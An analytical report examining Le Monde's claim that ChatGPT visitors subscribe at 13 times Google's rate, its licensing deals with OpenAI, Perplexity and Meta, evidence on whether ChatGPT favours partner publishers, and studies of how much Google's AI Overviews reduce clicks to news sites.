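The best data on how visitors from ChatGPT behave come from online shops. Kaiser and Schulze compared more than 50,000 purchases by these visitors with 164 million by visitors from other sources. Their study covered sites with combined annual revenue of $20 billion and ran from August 2024, when ChatGPT began linking to shops, to July 2025. Grips Intelligence, a market research company that employs Kaiser, supplied the data.

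Their main analysis covers the last six months of that period. It adjusts for the website, the device and the month, because ChatGPT sends more visitors to some kinds of shop than to others:

| Source of the visit | Likelihood of a purchase, compared with ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Affiliate links (sites that earn a commission on sales) | 86% higher |
| Paid search advertisements | 45% higher |
| Direct visits | 33% higher |
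| Email | 32% higher |
| Links on other websites | 24% higher |
| Unpaid search results | 13% higher |
| Paid social media advertisements | 53% lower |

(Kaiser and Schulze state the percentages for affiliate links, unpaid search and social media. The others follow from their regression results in the same way.)

The comparison with unpaid search is the closest to Dreyfus's, but in it ChatGPT's conversion rate was slightly lower. The difference was no longer statistically significant in several checks, including one limited to the last three months. ChatGPT's rate was also rising. In three of the four forecasting models, it approached the rate for unpaid search over the following year without reaching it.

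Visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to buy than those from unpaid search, email or direct visits in categories with complicated purchases, such as vehicles, finance and business services. Kaiser and Schulze had three AI models sort the categories by complexity, and the models placed news and media among the simplest, where ChatGPT did worst. Taken at face value, this counts against Dreyfus's claim. But choosing a newspaper subscription has little in common with choosing a car, and the study wasn't designed to measure newspaper subscriptions.

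Single sites can differ greatly from the average. Kaiser and Schulze cite an earlier report on one website where 15.9% of visitors from ChatGPT converted, nearly 9 times the 1.8% rate from unpaid search. Companies have more reason to publish striking results than dull ones. The same may be true of newspapers, in which case Le Monde's multiple of 13 would come from the top of a wide range.

Two small French examples show how unstable such results can be. In FW.MEDIA's *ChatGPT rapportait déjà des clients avant d'y vendre de la publicité* (2026), the consultant Yannick Ansquer reported that an office furniture shop earned €5.74 per visit from ChatGPT and €4.58 per visit from Google over a year. But the shop had only 543 visits from ChatGPT, and it earned nothing from those in the first six months. On a training company's French-language site, visitors from ChatGPT and Google were equally likely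 to ask about enrolling, while on its English-language site visitors from ChatGPT were about three times as likely to ask.

### What other publishers found

Publishers' results are closer to what Dreyfus said. In a study published in November 2025, Microsoft Clarity looked at one month of data from 1,277 publisher and news sites. The subscription rate was 1.34% for visitors from AI services, about 2.4 times the 0.55% rate for visitors from search engines. The sign-up rate was 1.66% for visitors from AI services, about 11 times the 0.15% rate for visitors from search engines.

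Among individual AI services, Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, had the highest subscription rate, at 15 times that of search, followed by Perplexity at 7 times and Google's Gemini at 3 times. Since Gemini came third, ChatGPT's rate was presumably no more than about 3 times that of search. The study also calls its figures click-through rates, so some of these "subscriptions" may be clicks on a subscribe button that never led to a payment.

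Karl Wells, the Washington Post's chief revenue officer, told Digiday that people who come from AI services subscribe at four to five times the rate of those from traditional search. Like Le Monde, the Post has an agreement with OpenAI. Owens reported in *Do AI chatbots send higher quality traffic to publishers?* that 9% of visitors to a one-person media newsletter from ChatGPT signed up for the free edition, compared with 2.5% from Google Search.

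At the publishers in Silberman's data, AI services brought in $15.50 in revenue per user, compared with $3.36 for search engines. A handful of companies, mostly ones that write for business readers, had most of the success. According to Piano (2026), AI services supplied only 0.23% of conversions in December 2025 and still brought in less than 0.5% of revenue in August 2026.

| Source | What it measured | AI services' figure ÷ search engines' |
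|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Clarity | subscriptions | 2.4 |
| Owens | free newsletter sign-ups, ChatGPT only | 3.6 |
| Digiday, on the Washington Post | subscriptions | 4 to 5 |
| Silberman | revenue per user | 4.6 |
| Microsoft Clarity | sign-ups | 11 |
| Le Monde | subscriptions, ChatGPT only | 13 |

Le Monde's multiple is the highest in the table, and the only other one above 5 is for sign-ups, which needn't involve payment. If Le Monde counted free registrations or very cheap trials as conversions, it could get 13 even if its paying subscribers behaved much like the Washington Post's. Its agreement with OpenAI may also give its articles more prominence in ChatGPT's answers.

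Langer warns that nearly all such figures come from companies that sell AI-related services or run an AI assistant. But one company in that business, BrightEdge, which sells search marketing software, found "near-zero" direct conversions from AI search, Digiday reported. That may reflect low traffic rather than a low conversion rate, because BrightEdge also found that AI search accounted for less than 1% of referrals.

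### Why newspapers may differ from shops

ChatGPT can replace a news article much more easily than a pair of shoes. Someone who wants shoes still has to go to a shop, so people who are only comparing prices click through along with those ready to buy. Shi and colleagues found that 9.5% of ChatGPT sessions led to a click when people were also browsing consumer brands' sites, compared with 5.4% overall. ChatGPT therefore seems to filter out fewer casual visitors for shops than for newspapers, so shops' conversion rates should rise less.

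Visitors from search engines are also more likely to buy from a shop than to subscribe to a newspaper. Many people who search for a product want to buy it, while most who search for news expect to read it free. In Kaiser and Schulze's data, the average site sold something on about 3.3% of all visits, six times the subscription rate that Microsoft Clarity found for search visitors to publishers. So the conversion rate that ChatGPT's visitors must exceed to outdo search visitors is much lower at a newspaper than at a shop.

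Last-click attribution may also undercount the sales that ChatGPT leads to more at shops than at newspapers. A shopper often compares several products after leaving the chatbot and returns to the shop through Google, which then gets the credit. A newspaper reader sees the paywall as soon as the article opens and can subscribe immediately.

Finally, people who already subscribe to a newspaper can't subscribe again. Le Monde has more than half a million digital subscribers, and some of them reach its site by typing its name into Google. Those visits lower Google's conversion rate unless Le Monde leaves them out, though they don't show how well Google finds new readers. If subscribers made half of the visits from Google Search and none of those from ChatGPT, ChatGPT's conversion rate among people who could subscribe would be 6.5 times Google's, instead of 13 times.

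## What did Le Monde get from its agreement with OpenAI?

Le Monde got money, links in ChatGPT's answers and the use of OpenAI's technology. In return, OpenAI can use Le Monde's articles to train its models and to answer questions in ChatGPT. The contract may well bring Le Monde more visits from ChatGPT, but there is much less reason to think it makes each visitor more likely to subscribe, which is what the multiple of 13 measures.

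### The contract of March 2024

Le Monde and OpenAI reached their agreement on 13 March 2024. It runs for several years and was the first between a French news organisation and a major AI company, according to *The partnership agreement between Le Monde and OpenAI* (2024), a commentary by the French law firm DDG. OpenAI announced it alongside a similar agreement with Prisa Media, the Spanish publisher of El País.

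When ChatGPT uses an article from Le Monde, it has to show the newspaper's logo, the article's title and a link. The contract excludes photographs and stories from news agencies, presumably because Le Monde often doesn't own the rights to them. According to Search Engine Journal, Dreyfus said Le Monde had insisted that ChatGPT cite it systematically.

This concession mattered in March 2024 because ChatGPT's users could rarely tell where an answer came from. It sets Le Monde apart less today because, as Tobitt reported in *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers* (2026), ChatGPT's search feature, which began to roll out in October 2024, links to many publishers that have no contract. If Le Monde still has an advantage, it is that ChatGPT cites it more often or more prominently than it would without the agreement.

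Le Monde has used OpenAI's technology mainly for translation and audio. OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026) describes how the editors of the English edition put their translation style guide into ChatGPT models in 2025. That year Le Monde also began using OpenAI's models to read every article aloud as soon as it appears. These tools are useful, but Le Monde had alternatives. DDG notes that the newspaper was already translating with the program DeepL and testing audio articles with Microsoft before it signed with OpenAI.

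### The agreements with Perplexity and Meta

Le Monde signed two more agreements in 2025. Perplexity runs a search engine that answers questions with AI, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram.

| | OpenAI | Perplexity | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 | May 2025 | December 2025 |
| May use articles in answers | yes | yes | yes |
| May train models on articles | yes | no | not mentioned |
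| Links to Le Monde | yes | yes | yes |
| Technology for Le Monde | translation, audio and other projects | Sonar, an answer engine | not mentioned |

The biggest difference between Le Monde's agreements with OpenAI and Perplexity is that OpenAI's allows training on the articles. If Le Monde ends its agreement with Perplexity, Perplexity can stop using the articles in its answers, but OpenAI can't easily remove what a finished model has learned from them.

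Perplexity gave Le Monde access to Sonar, which the newspaper was gradually adding to its site and apps, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Snares 'Le Monde,' Will Help Readers Find Answers To Questions*. Reuters' *France's Le Monde enters into content partnership with AI startup Perplexity* (2025) adds that Le Monde planned to develop new AI products with Perplexity's technology.

The agreement with Meta lets the company's assistant, Meta AI, use Le Monde's current articles. *Meta signs raft of AI content licensing deals* (Ponsford, 2025) lists the other publishers that Meta announced at the same time, including CNN, Fox News and USA Today. Le Monde was the only one that wasn't American.

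Neither of the later agreements can have done much for the subscriber figures, which concern ChatGPT.

### How much money is involved?

Le Monde hasn't said what any of the three companies pays. The Reuters Institute's *France* (2026), a country report by Alice Antheaume of the Sciences Po journalism school, describes OpenAI's payment as significant but gives no amount. Such secrecy is normal. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) counted 91 agreements between AI companies and news publishers and found publicly reported values for only two, Meta's with News Corp (up to $50 million a year) and Amazon's with the New York Times ($20 million to $25 million a year).

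Le Monde gives 25% of its revenue from the three agreements to its staff journalists as a yearly bonus, Brooker reported. This figure is sometimes garbled into a claim that licensing supplies 25% of Le Monde's revenue, which is almost certainly wrong. Le Monde takes in about €155 million a year, half of its group's revenue, so if the claim were true, licensing would bring in about €39 million. The journalists' share would then be nearly €10 million, or about €17,000 a year for each of the 570 people in the newsroom.

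A figure of €39 million also seems too high to fit Le Monde's accounts. Digital business makes up 52% of its revenue, or about €81 million, and digital-only subscribers bring in €72 million. That leaves roughly €9 million for online advertising, licensing and all other digital income. This estimate could be off by several million euros because it combines a total for 2024 with figures for 2025, and it doesn't hold if Le Monde counts licensing outside its digital business. Still, licensing probably supplies well under 10% of the newspaper's revenue.

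Even a small payment could matter to the group's profit, which was €10.6 million before tax in 2024, according to CJR's *A Battle over Donations in French Journalism* (2026). If the AI companies paid €4 million a year, Le Monde would keep €3 million after the journalists' share, more than a quarter of that profit. The 2024 profit may already include money from OpenAI. Dreyfus told CJR that he treats income from AI companies as secondary and doesn't build the business on it. This seems prudent, because the contracts can end and he has no rich owner to fall back on. The endowment fund that owns most of Le Monde can't legally finance its operations.

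OpenAI's fee can be worth more to Le Monde than the subscribers who come through ChatGPT. A digital subscriber paying €12 a month brings in €144 a year, so it takes about 6,900 subscribers to bring in €1 million a year. If ChatGPT brings Le Monde only a few hundred subscribers a month, the fee could be the larger benefit for the first year or two. Dreyfus told Brooker that the agreements had brought "a significant amount of new revenue", but he didn't say how much came from fees and how much from subscriptions.

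French law entitles journalists to an "appropriate and equitable" share of what publishers earn from their "neighbouring right", a right related to copyright that lets publishers charge online platforms for reusing their articles. OpenAI's payments include some of this income, as DDG explains. So Le Monde would have had to give its journalists something, though Dreyfus presented the bonus as the company's decision.

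The bonus also gives Le Monde's reporters a little more money when OpenAI pays more. If the company divides the money equally, each €1 million in fees adds about €440 to each person's yearly bonus. When they signed, Le Monde's managers said the agreement would not limit reporters' freedom to investigate OpenAI.

### Does ChatGPT cite its partners more often?

Dreyfus believes the agreements have made Le Monde more visible. "We are much better referenced on those players," he told Brooker. Le Monde does seem to do well in ChatGPT. In May 2026 La Revue des médias, a magazine from France's national audiovisual institute, INA, compared the audiences that French news organisations get from the chatbot. White (2026), in *ChatGPT-Generated Audience*, shared the article under a headline saying that Le Monde "crushes the competition" in France. White's entry doesn't include the size of the lead or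 INA's method of measuring it.

Even a very large lead wouldn't show that the contract caused it. Le Monde has roughly twice as many digital subscribers as Le Figaro, so it would probably get more visits from ChatGPT even if OpenAI had signed with neither. OpenAI also chooses partners that are already prominent. According to the Reuters Institute, it appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Varun Shetty, OpenAI's vice president of media partnerships, said the company had looked for a few trusted publishers in each country where many people used ChatGPT. Dreyfus thinks AI companies came to Le Monde because it has the largest newsroom in France.

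A fairer test would compare the same publishers on different chatbots. Suppose ChatGPT cites Le Monde six times as often as Le Figaro, while Google's Gemini cites it three times as often. Le Monde's size and reputation should help it about equally on both, so the doubled lead would come from something specific to ChatGPT, and its contract with OpenAI would be an obvious candidate.

OtterlyAI and PressRanger ran a similar analysis of 129 million citations that seven AI services made in June 2026. On ChatGPT, news pages from OpenAI's partners received an average of 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers with no licensing agreement. Much of the difference could come from the partners' size.

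The more informative comparison is for publishers that signed only with OpenAI. ChatGPT cited their pages 112% more than unlicensed publishers' pages, and the other services cited them 45% more. These publishers therefore did about 46% better on ChatGPT than their results elsewhere would predict (2.12 / 1.45 ≈ 1.46). Publishers that signed only with Google had no such advantage on Google's services, and those that signed only with Perplexity had very little on Perplexity.

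This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's partners have an advantage on ChatGPT, but it may not apply to Le Monde. English-language publications received 89% of the citations to licensed publishers. Most citations went to product recommendations, buying guides and reviews, and dated news articles accounted for only 5%. The averages also leave out pages that no chatbot cited. OtterlyAI sells software for tracking citations in AI answers, and PressRanger helps companies get press coverage, so both benefit when marketing departments take an interest in AI citations. The companies describe the result as an association, and OpenAI may have signed with publishers whose pages already suited ChatGPT.

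German evidence is closer to Le Monde's situation because it concerns news in a European language. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, examined whether ChatGPT favours licensed publishers. Over five weeks, the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers to questions about the news. Some came from ChatGPT's website and others from OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The Decoder reported that welt.de and bild.de, two newspaper sites owned by OpenAI's partner Axel Springer, made up about 13% of references on the website but only 2% through the API.

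The publishers were the same on the website and through the API, so their size alone can't explain the difference. But the website favoured well-known news organisations in general. Public broadcasters' share was nearly three times as high on the website (34.6%) as through the API (12.2%). Axel Springer's was more than six times as high, so its sites gained more than the general preference would suggest. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two versions choose different sources.

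*The new gatekeepers*, by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs, describes another German study that also found that welt.de dominated. ChatGPT cited it more often than the rest of its ten most-cited sources combined. The researchers suggested that the contract with Axel Springer might be one reason.

British results are more mixed. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) put 100 news questions to four AI services. ChatGPT used the Guardian, one of OpenAI's partners, in 58% of its answers. But Gemini used it in 53%, so a contract with OpenAI can't be the main reason for the Guardian's prominence. Reuters and the Independent came next on ChatGPT, and Tobitt doesn't list either among OpenAI's partners.

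The BBC, which tries to keep AI companies away from its content, didn't appear in any of ChatGPT's answers, although Google's AI Overviews used it for more than half of the questions. Blocking may therefore reduce a publisher's visibility more than a contract increases it. The New York Times is a partial exception, because it does well in AI referrals despite blocking OpenAI.

A contract with OpenAI didn't guarantee accurate citations either, at least when ChatGPT's search feature was new. An early test found that the chatbot often misquoted or misrepresented articles from the New York Post and The Atlantic, both OpenAI partners, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers*. ChatGPT also sometimes linked to a copy of an article on another site, which would have lost the original publisher the visit.

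### Does the contract explain the subscriber figure?

More citations should bring more visits, but that alone wouldn't change the conversion rate, which is calculated per visit. In the invented example from earlier, 10,000 visits a month from ChatGPT bring a newspaper 130 subscribers. Suppose a contract had raised the newspaper's citations by 46% and clicks had risen in proportion. Without the contract, it would get about 6,850 visits and 89 subscribers. The contract would therefore add 41 subscribers a month, but the conversion rate would still be 1.3% and the multiple would still be 13.

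The contract could indirectly affect the rate at which visitors from ChatGPT subscribe. A logo shows people before they click that the link leads to Le Monde, so those who never pay for news may skip it. The license may also let ChatGPT use more of each article. If that makes its answers fuller, fewer casual readers will click through, which would raise the multiple but reduce visits. However, a prominent link could attract more casual readers and lower the rate.

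The evidence from 2026 suggests that other things matter more than the contract. It was in force all year, while ChatGPT's multiple against Facebook more than tripled and then fell most of the way back. Le Monde's record summer came more than two years after it signed. The Washington Post, which also has an agreement with OpenAI, reports a much smaller multiple than Le Monde. The Post's multiple is still about twice what Microsoft Clarity found at news sites in general, so a contract may help a little. But people may be more willing to pay for the Post and Le Monde simply because they are famous newspapers.

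Comparing Le Monde before and after March 2024 wouldn't show what it gained from the agreement, because ChatGPT's search feature didn't exist when the contract began. OpenAI could find out by showing some users Le Monde's links without the logo, or by citing the newspaper only as often as it would cite an unlicensed one. Either test would need Le Monde's consent, since the contract guarantees both the logo and the citations.

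### Keeping other crawlers out

Le Monde can charge AI companies only if they can't easily take its articles for free. In 2023 it and several other French news organisations barred AI companies from using their sites to train models without permission. The ban gave OpenAI a reason to negotiate, although it couldn't undo any earlier copying.

A ban alone doesn't stop a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them. Le Monde therefore uses software from Fastly, a company whose servers stand between a website and its visitors. According to Tobin, the software looks for behaviour that no human reader could produce and identifies the crawler before it has any real contact with Le Monde's systems. Le Monde can then block the crawler or send it into a growing maze of decoy pages, where it wastes computing power and never reaches the real articles.

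Paul Laleu, Le Monde's chief technology officer, said that some intruders pretend to be Google's crawler, which most websites let in so that they appear in search results. If that fails, they may try to get around the paywall, or buy a subscription and redistribute what they can read. The last method is especially hard to stop because the intruder has a valid account.

Le Monde still admits what it calls good bots, those whose owners give it something in return, so its policy is more selective than the BBC's. It gives its articles to AI companies that pay and uses Fastly to block crawlers from those that don't. Le Monde hasn't published how many crawlers it blocks or how many get through, and some unlicensed AI services probably still use information from its articles to answer questions.

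### What OpenAI says about traffic and advertising

OpenAI used to present visits to their sites as a large part of what publishers would gain. Press Gazette reported that when OpenAI's search feature was still a prototype called SearchGPT, Shetty said it would compensate publishers through "significant incremental traffic from new audiences".

By June 2026 Shetty had changed his emphasis. He told a congress of news publishers in Marseille that he didn't see traffic as the "core value" of appearing in ChatGPT's search feature. He acknowledged that it might send fewer visits than publishers had expected, but said partners had told OpenAI that these visitors could stay longer or be more likely to subscribe. He called these reports anecdotal. They are consistent with Dreyfus's claim, but they can't be treated as independent evidence for it because Le Monde may have been one of the partners that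 supplied them.

Shetty also described a conflict between two of OpenAI's aims: making an answer complete enough to satisfy the user, and giving people reasons to click through to the original report. A small change in that balance could noticeably change both the number of visits Le Monde gets and the share of them that lead to subscriptions. OpenAI sets that balance, and it changed ChatGPT's links abruptly in May 2026.

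When Le Monde's chief was asked in Marseille whether OpenAI would share revenue from the ads it was testing in ChatGPT when they appeared next to publishers' content, he replied, "Not at this point." Perplexity began sharing ad revenue with publishers in late 2024, but later removed ads because it worried about losing users' trust. Prorata, a smaller AI company, has promised publishers half of its ad revenue. For now, Le Monde's income from ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's payments and from readers who subscribe.

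OpenAI also hasn't given publishers a dashboard showing how ChatGPT uses their articles. The dashboard was still only planned, according to Purple Publish, a supplier to publishers that wrote about the congress. Le Monde can count the people who click through to its site, but it may not know how many read its reporting in ChatGPT without clicking.

### Dreyfus's own interest

Dreyfus is defending a contract that he signed. If ChatGPT's visitors subscribe at a high rate, he made a good decision, so he has good reason to choose the comparison that shows this best. A subscription rate 260 times that of Google Discover's visitors sounds better than the number of subscribers, which he hasn't given.

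He also negotiated with the AI companies directly, although Le Monde belongs to APIG, the alliance of French general-news publishers. He thinks such alliances are better at lobbying than at bargaining. In Marseille he said Le Monde wasn't joining SPUR, another group of publishers, because collective bargaining is too slow. David Buttle, who helped design SPUR, answered that a publisher with its own contract has only the illusion of control, and that AI companies are paying to avoid lawsuits rather than to gain access.

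Even if Buttle is right about OpenAI's motives, Le Monde did not necessarily make a bad bargain, since it would receive the same fee whatever OpenAI's reasons for paying. But a company that pays mainly to avoid being sued has less reason to care whether its partners gain readers, and may offer less when the contract is renewed.

None of this makes Dreyfus's figure false. Only Le Monde can count both its visits from ChatGPT and the subscriptions that follow, so no disinterested party could have produced the figure. People without such a contract have seen the same pattern, though with much smaller multiples, and it isn't clear that Le Monde's contract explains the difference.

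## How much has AI reduced visits to news sites?

AI has reduced visits to news sites, but probably by much less than the one-third drop that French publishers cite. When Google shows an AI Overview, people click on ordinary search results about 40% less often. However, Overviews appear for only a minority of news searches, and most news sites get no more than half of their visits from search. French news sites lost more than a fifth of their visits in the year to September 2026, but the decline began in April, three months before Google launched AI Overviews in France.

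AI can reduce visits to news sites in two ways. People who see an AI Overview on Google may not click on anything, and people who ask a chatbot instead of searching may never see a list of links to newspapers. Researchers know much more about the effect of Overviews because they can compare Google searches with and without one. When someone asks ChatGPT instead of opening a newspaper, the newspaper has no record of the missed visit.

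### From search visits to all visits

Suppose a news site gets 1 million visits a month, half of them from search engines. If its search visits fall by 30%, it loses 150,000 visits, or 15% of the total. The calculation is:

fall in all visits = share of visits from search × fall in search visits

This assumes that visits from all other sources stay steady. Search Engine Journal reported that Dreyfus made the same argument when INfluencia asked him about the publishers' figure.

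Le Monde's own loss would be smaller than 15%, because 36% of its group's traffic comes through the apps. If search engines bring half of the rest, a 30% fall in search visits would cut Le Monde's traffic by just under 10%.

The result also depends on what counts as search. Virginie Clève, a consultant who works with several French news organisations, said in mind Media's *AI Overviews en France* (2026) that Google Discover supplies 75% to 90% of editorial sites' search traffic. In France, AI Overviews appear in Google Search but not yet in Discover. If the half of visits that Dreyfus attributes to search engines includes Discover, and Discover makes up three quarters of that half, Google Search brings 12.5% of visits. Losing 30% of those would reduce a site's traffic by less than 4%.

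Across large groups of news sites, search traffic has also fallen much more than total traffic. At the sites that Chartbeat measures, page views from Google Search fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, while average weekly page views from all sources fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025. Piano's customers lost 36% of their search traffic in 2025 but 9% of their total audience. Visits from other sources made up for some of the loss; Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) mentions direct visits and clicks between pages on the same site.

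These figures don't show how much of the fall in search traffic AI caused. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute, who published Chartbeat's data, was unsure how much of the decline was due to AI Overviews, according to Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*.

### The French complaint and Arcom's estimate

Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, along with AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine. It had brought Overviews to nine other European countries, including Germany and Switzerland, in March 2025. APIG, a newspaper alliance that includes Le Monde, complained to France's competition authority on 11 August 2026.

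APIG objects to Google launching the summaries before negotiating over payment, not to the summaries themselves. It argues that this breaks Google's 2022 commitments to bargain with publishers in good faith. PPC Land reported that those commitments bind Google until July 2027. Google replied that it had adjusted its payments to the press to account for the new features, and that publishers can choose whether to appear in them (Duchêne, *Google AI summaries*, 2026). But the choice applies to a whole site, so a newspaper can't offer Google its recipes while withholding its investigations. On 30 October, a coalition of French publishers took its own complaint to the European Commission (Burnod, *Google AI Overview*, 2026).

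APIG's only figure for lost traffic, 33% to 38%, comes from Arcom, the French regulator of broadcasting and online platforms. The figure covers European countries where the summaries were already available, so it can't include France, but a news story that Euronext carried applied it to the French publishers' sites.

Even the meaning of the percentages is unclear. Duchêne quotes "between 33% and 38% traffic loss attributable to AI-generated summaries". CEPIC's *Google's AI services* (2026), an English translation of APIG's statement, instead says Arcom estimates that "between 33% and 38% of traffic loss is attributable" to the summaries. If the translation is right, a site that had lost 30% of its visits would have lost only 10 or 11 percentage points to AI. The translation is probably just loose.

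APIG's statement doesn't explain how Arcom made the estimate, nor do Duchêne and PPC Land. The lower end is the same as Chartbeat's 33% fall in page views from Google Search. This may be a coincidence, but if Arcom relied on similar data, its estimate includes the effects of every other cause of the decline as well as AI.

Dreyfus takes the figure to mean visits from Google Search, which is more plausible than a drop in total visits. If search brings half of a site's traffic, search visits would have to fall by 66% to 76% for total traffic to fall by 33% to 38%. That is about twice the drop that Chartbeat and Piano found.

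### French news sites since July 2026

About seven weeks after the launch, Dreyfus said that Le Monde's audience hadn't dropped suddenly, apart from the usual seasonal changes. He also pointed to Le Monde in English, whose readers are mainly in the United States, England, Scandinavia and India, where Google already showed AI Overviews. The English edition's traffic rose 7% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

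The English edition's growth is weak evidence that Overviews do no harm. Americans have had Overviews by default since May 2024, so both half-years came after the launch for the edition's American readers. The edition is also only four years old and might have grown faster without Overviews.

Like Dreyfus, others saw no dramatic change early on. Florent Rimbert, who is responsible for digital development at APIG, said the first reports showed no massive impact, even though APIG had filed the complaint. APIG had no combined figures, and a Google anti-spam update in August made some sites' traffic harder to interpret. Jean-Paul Dietsch of the audience certifier ACPM saw no collapse in August either, but considered the month too unusual to judge.

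Figures for September look much worse. *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (Smyrnaios, 2026) uses Similarweb estimates to compare seven French news sites with six British ones. Britain had AI Overviews long before France, so the British sites show roughly how French sites would have done without a launch that summer. If the launch had caused a sudden drop in visits, French sites should have started to do worse than British ones after July.

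| Median change, September 2025 to September 2026 | French sites | British sites |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | −22.1% | −26.6% |
| Visits from search results | −26.4% | −31.6% |

French sites did slightly better than British ones. In search, they had done worse by seven percentage points in July and ten in August, but better in September. Smyrnaios concludes that thirteen sites are too few for such differences to mean anything. The comparison is therefore evidence against a very large shock in France, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

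The French decline also started too early for AI Overviews to explain it. It began in April, just as Google finished changing how it ranks websites. About fourteen French domains lost positions from that change for every one that gained. Pubstack, an advertising technology company, found that ad auctions on French publishers' sites were down 12% in July 2026 from a year earlier and 14.6% in August. France had AI Overviews for only the last ten days of July, so most of that month's fall must have another cause.

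In Smyrnaios's figures, the fall in search visits accounts for only about half of the total decline. Search brings these sites between a third and nearly half of their visits. If its share was 40%, a 26.4% fall in search visits would remove 10.6% of all visits, but the sites lost 22.1%, so visits from other sources must have fallen by about 19%. This estimate is rough because the median site for search visits may not be the median site for all visits. AI Overviews can't explain the drop in visits from people typing in a newspaper's address or following a link from Facebook.

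Smyrnaios's timeline supports Dreyfus's statement that there was no sudden drop in July. But a newspaper can still lose a fifth of its visits gradually over several months. In the interview, Dreyfus didn't give a breakdown of Le Monde's visits from Google Search, so outsiders can't tell whether the newspaper escaped the decline or made up for it elsewhere.

The search software company Ahrefs did find an early change across French websites in general. Its study of 963 sites, described in *AI Overviews* (Fernandez, 2026), compared the 28 days before the launch with the nine days after. Median clicks from Google fell by 8.8%, and by 12.3% at sites with .fr addresses. Many French people go on holiday in late July, so clicks might have fallen anyway. The click-through rate, the share of appearances in search results that lead to a click, is a better guide because it doesn't fall just from people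 searching less. It fell by 5.7% overall, but by 23.1% at sites where more than a fifth of queries produced an Overview. This suggests that Overviews did reduce clicks, and that most sites had few queries that produced one.

### What happened at Le Temps

The Swiss daily Le Temps has more than a year of experience with AI Overviews, which Google launched in Switzerland on 26 March 2025. Google didn't say which queries produced an Overview, so the newspaper built its own system. Its staff took the queries that brought the most readers and used a tool called SerpApi to check the results page for each. They then divided the queries into three groups:

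| Queries | Share with an AI Overview in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| About Le Temps itself | 2.7% |
| About the news | 13.5% |
| About services and subjects that don't date | 17% |
| All queries | 15% |

The share for news had stayed the same for a year, while the share for services had risen from 14%. Bérengère Farcot, the newspaper's head of marketing and audience, told mind Media that the click-through rate on the same news queries fell from 7.2% to 4.3% once an AI Overview appeared, a drop of 40%. Yet the site's total traffic stayed at about 15 million page views a month, and she saw no effect on advertising revenue.

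Farcot credits growth in visits from Discover. But Le Temps would have lost very little even without that growth. If 13.5% of news queries have an Overview and each of those loses 40% of its clicks, the newspaper loses about 5% of its clicks from news queries. Google supplies nearly 70% of its traffic, and more than half of that comes from Discover, so Google Search brings in less than 35% of the total. Losing 5% of those visits would reduce total traffic by less than 2%, which would be hard to see among the normal ups and downs of the news.

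The 40% figure itself comes from a before-and-after comparison. Such comparisons are less reliable for news because readers' interest in a story changes, as do the articles competing for their clicks. Some of the drop might have happened without an Overview.

Discover visits may also be a poor substitute for search visits at a newspaper that sells subscriptions. Le Monde's figures from November imply that a visit from Google Search is 20 times as likely to end in a subscription as one from Discover. If Le Temps's readers behave similarly, the paper would need 20 extra Discover visits to make up for the subscriptions lost with each search visit, so its traffic could hold steady while it gained fewer new subscribers. Farcot is more worried about Google putting AI summaries into Discover, as it already does in the United States.

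### How many clicks does an AI Overview take away?

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment published in 2026 by Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University. They studied 1,065 people who used Chrome on desktop computers, and hid AI Overviews from some of them for two weeks. Because they chose these people at random, the groups should otherwise have behaved alike.

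Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5%, PPC Land reported. Clicks on advertisements didn't change, and people who saw Overviews weren't measurably more satisfied with their searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an earlier version of the study, which gave similar figures of 38% and 33%.

The participants in the experiment were volunteers, who may have been more active and knowledgeable than the average person, and none of them was using a phone. The result also covers clicks to every kind of website, so the figure for news alone could be higher or lower.

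Several studies without random assignment have reached similar results. In 2025 the Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 Americans, who clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. They stopped browsing after 26% of results pages with a summary and 16% of those without one.

Pew's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summaries on clicks, because Google doesn't choose at random which searches get one. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types a long question may want a single fact, and might have clicked less often even without a summary.

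In Germany, the search data company Sistrix analysed 100 million searches and found that 57% of those without an AI Overview led to a click on an ordinary result, compared with 33% of those with one. The click-through rate for the top result fell from 27% to 11%. *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* (Brooker, 2025) reports that in Britain, the search company Authoritas found that publishers' click-through rates fell by almost 50% per query. That research was part of a legal complaint against Google, so publishers had an interest in a large number.

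| Study | Comparison | Fall in clicks with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | Overviews shown or hidden at random | 39.8% |
| Pew | American searches with and without a summary | 47% |
| Sistrix | German searches with and without an Overview | 42% |
| Authoritas | British publishers' results with and without an Overview | almost 50% |

(The percentages for Pew and Sistrix follow from the click rates above.)

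The randomised experiment gives the lowest figure in the table, as one would expect if the other comparisons include some searches that rarely lead to clicks anyway. But the difference is small, so a fall of about 40% on the affected searches seems fairly reliable.

The effect on a site's total search visits is much smaller, because most searches don't produce an Overview. In Germany about 20% do. If Overviews reduce clicks on those searches by 40%, a site loses 8% of its search visits. At that rate, a site would lose 33% only if Overviews appeared on more than 80% of its searches. Arcom's range therefore makes most sense as the loss on searches that show an Overview, though Arcom may have meant something else.

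### A natural experiment on Wikipedia

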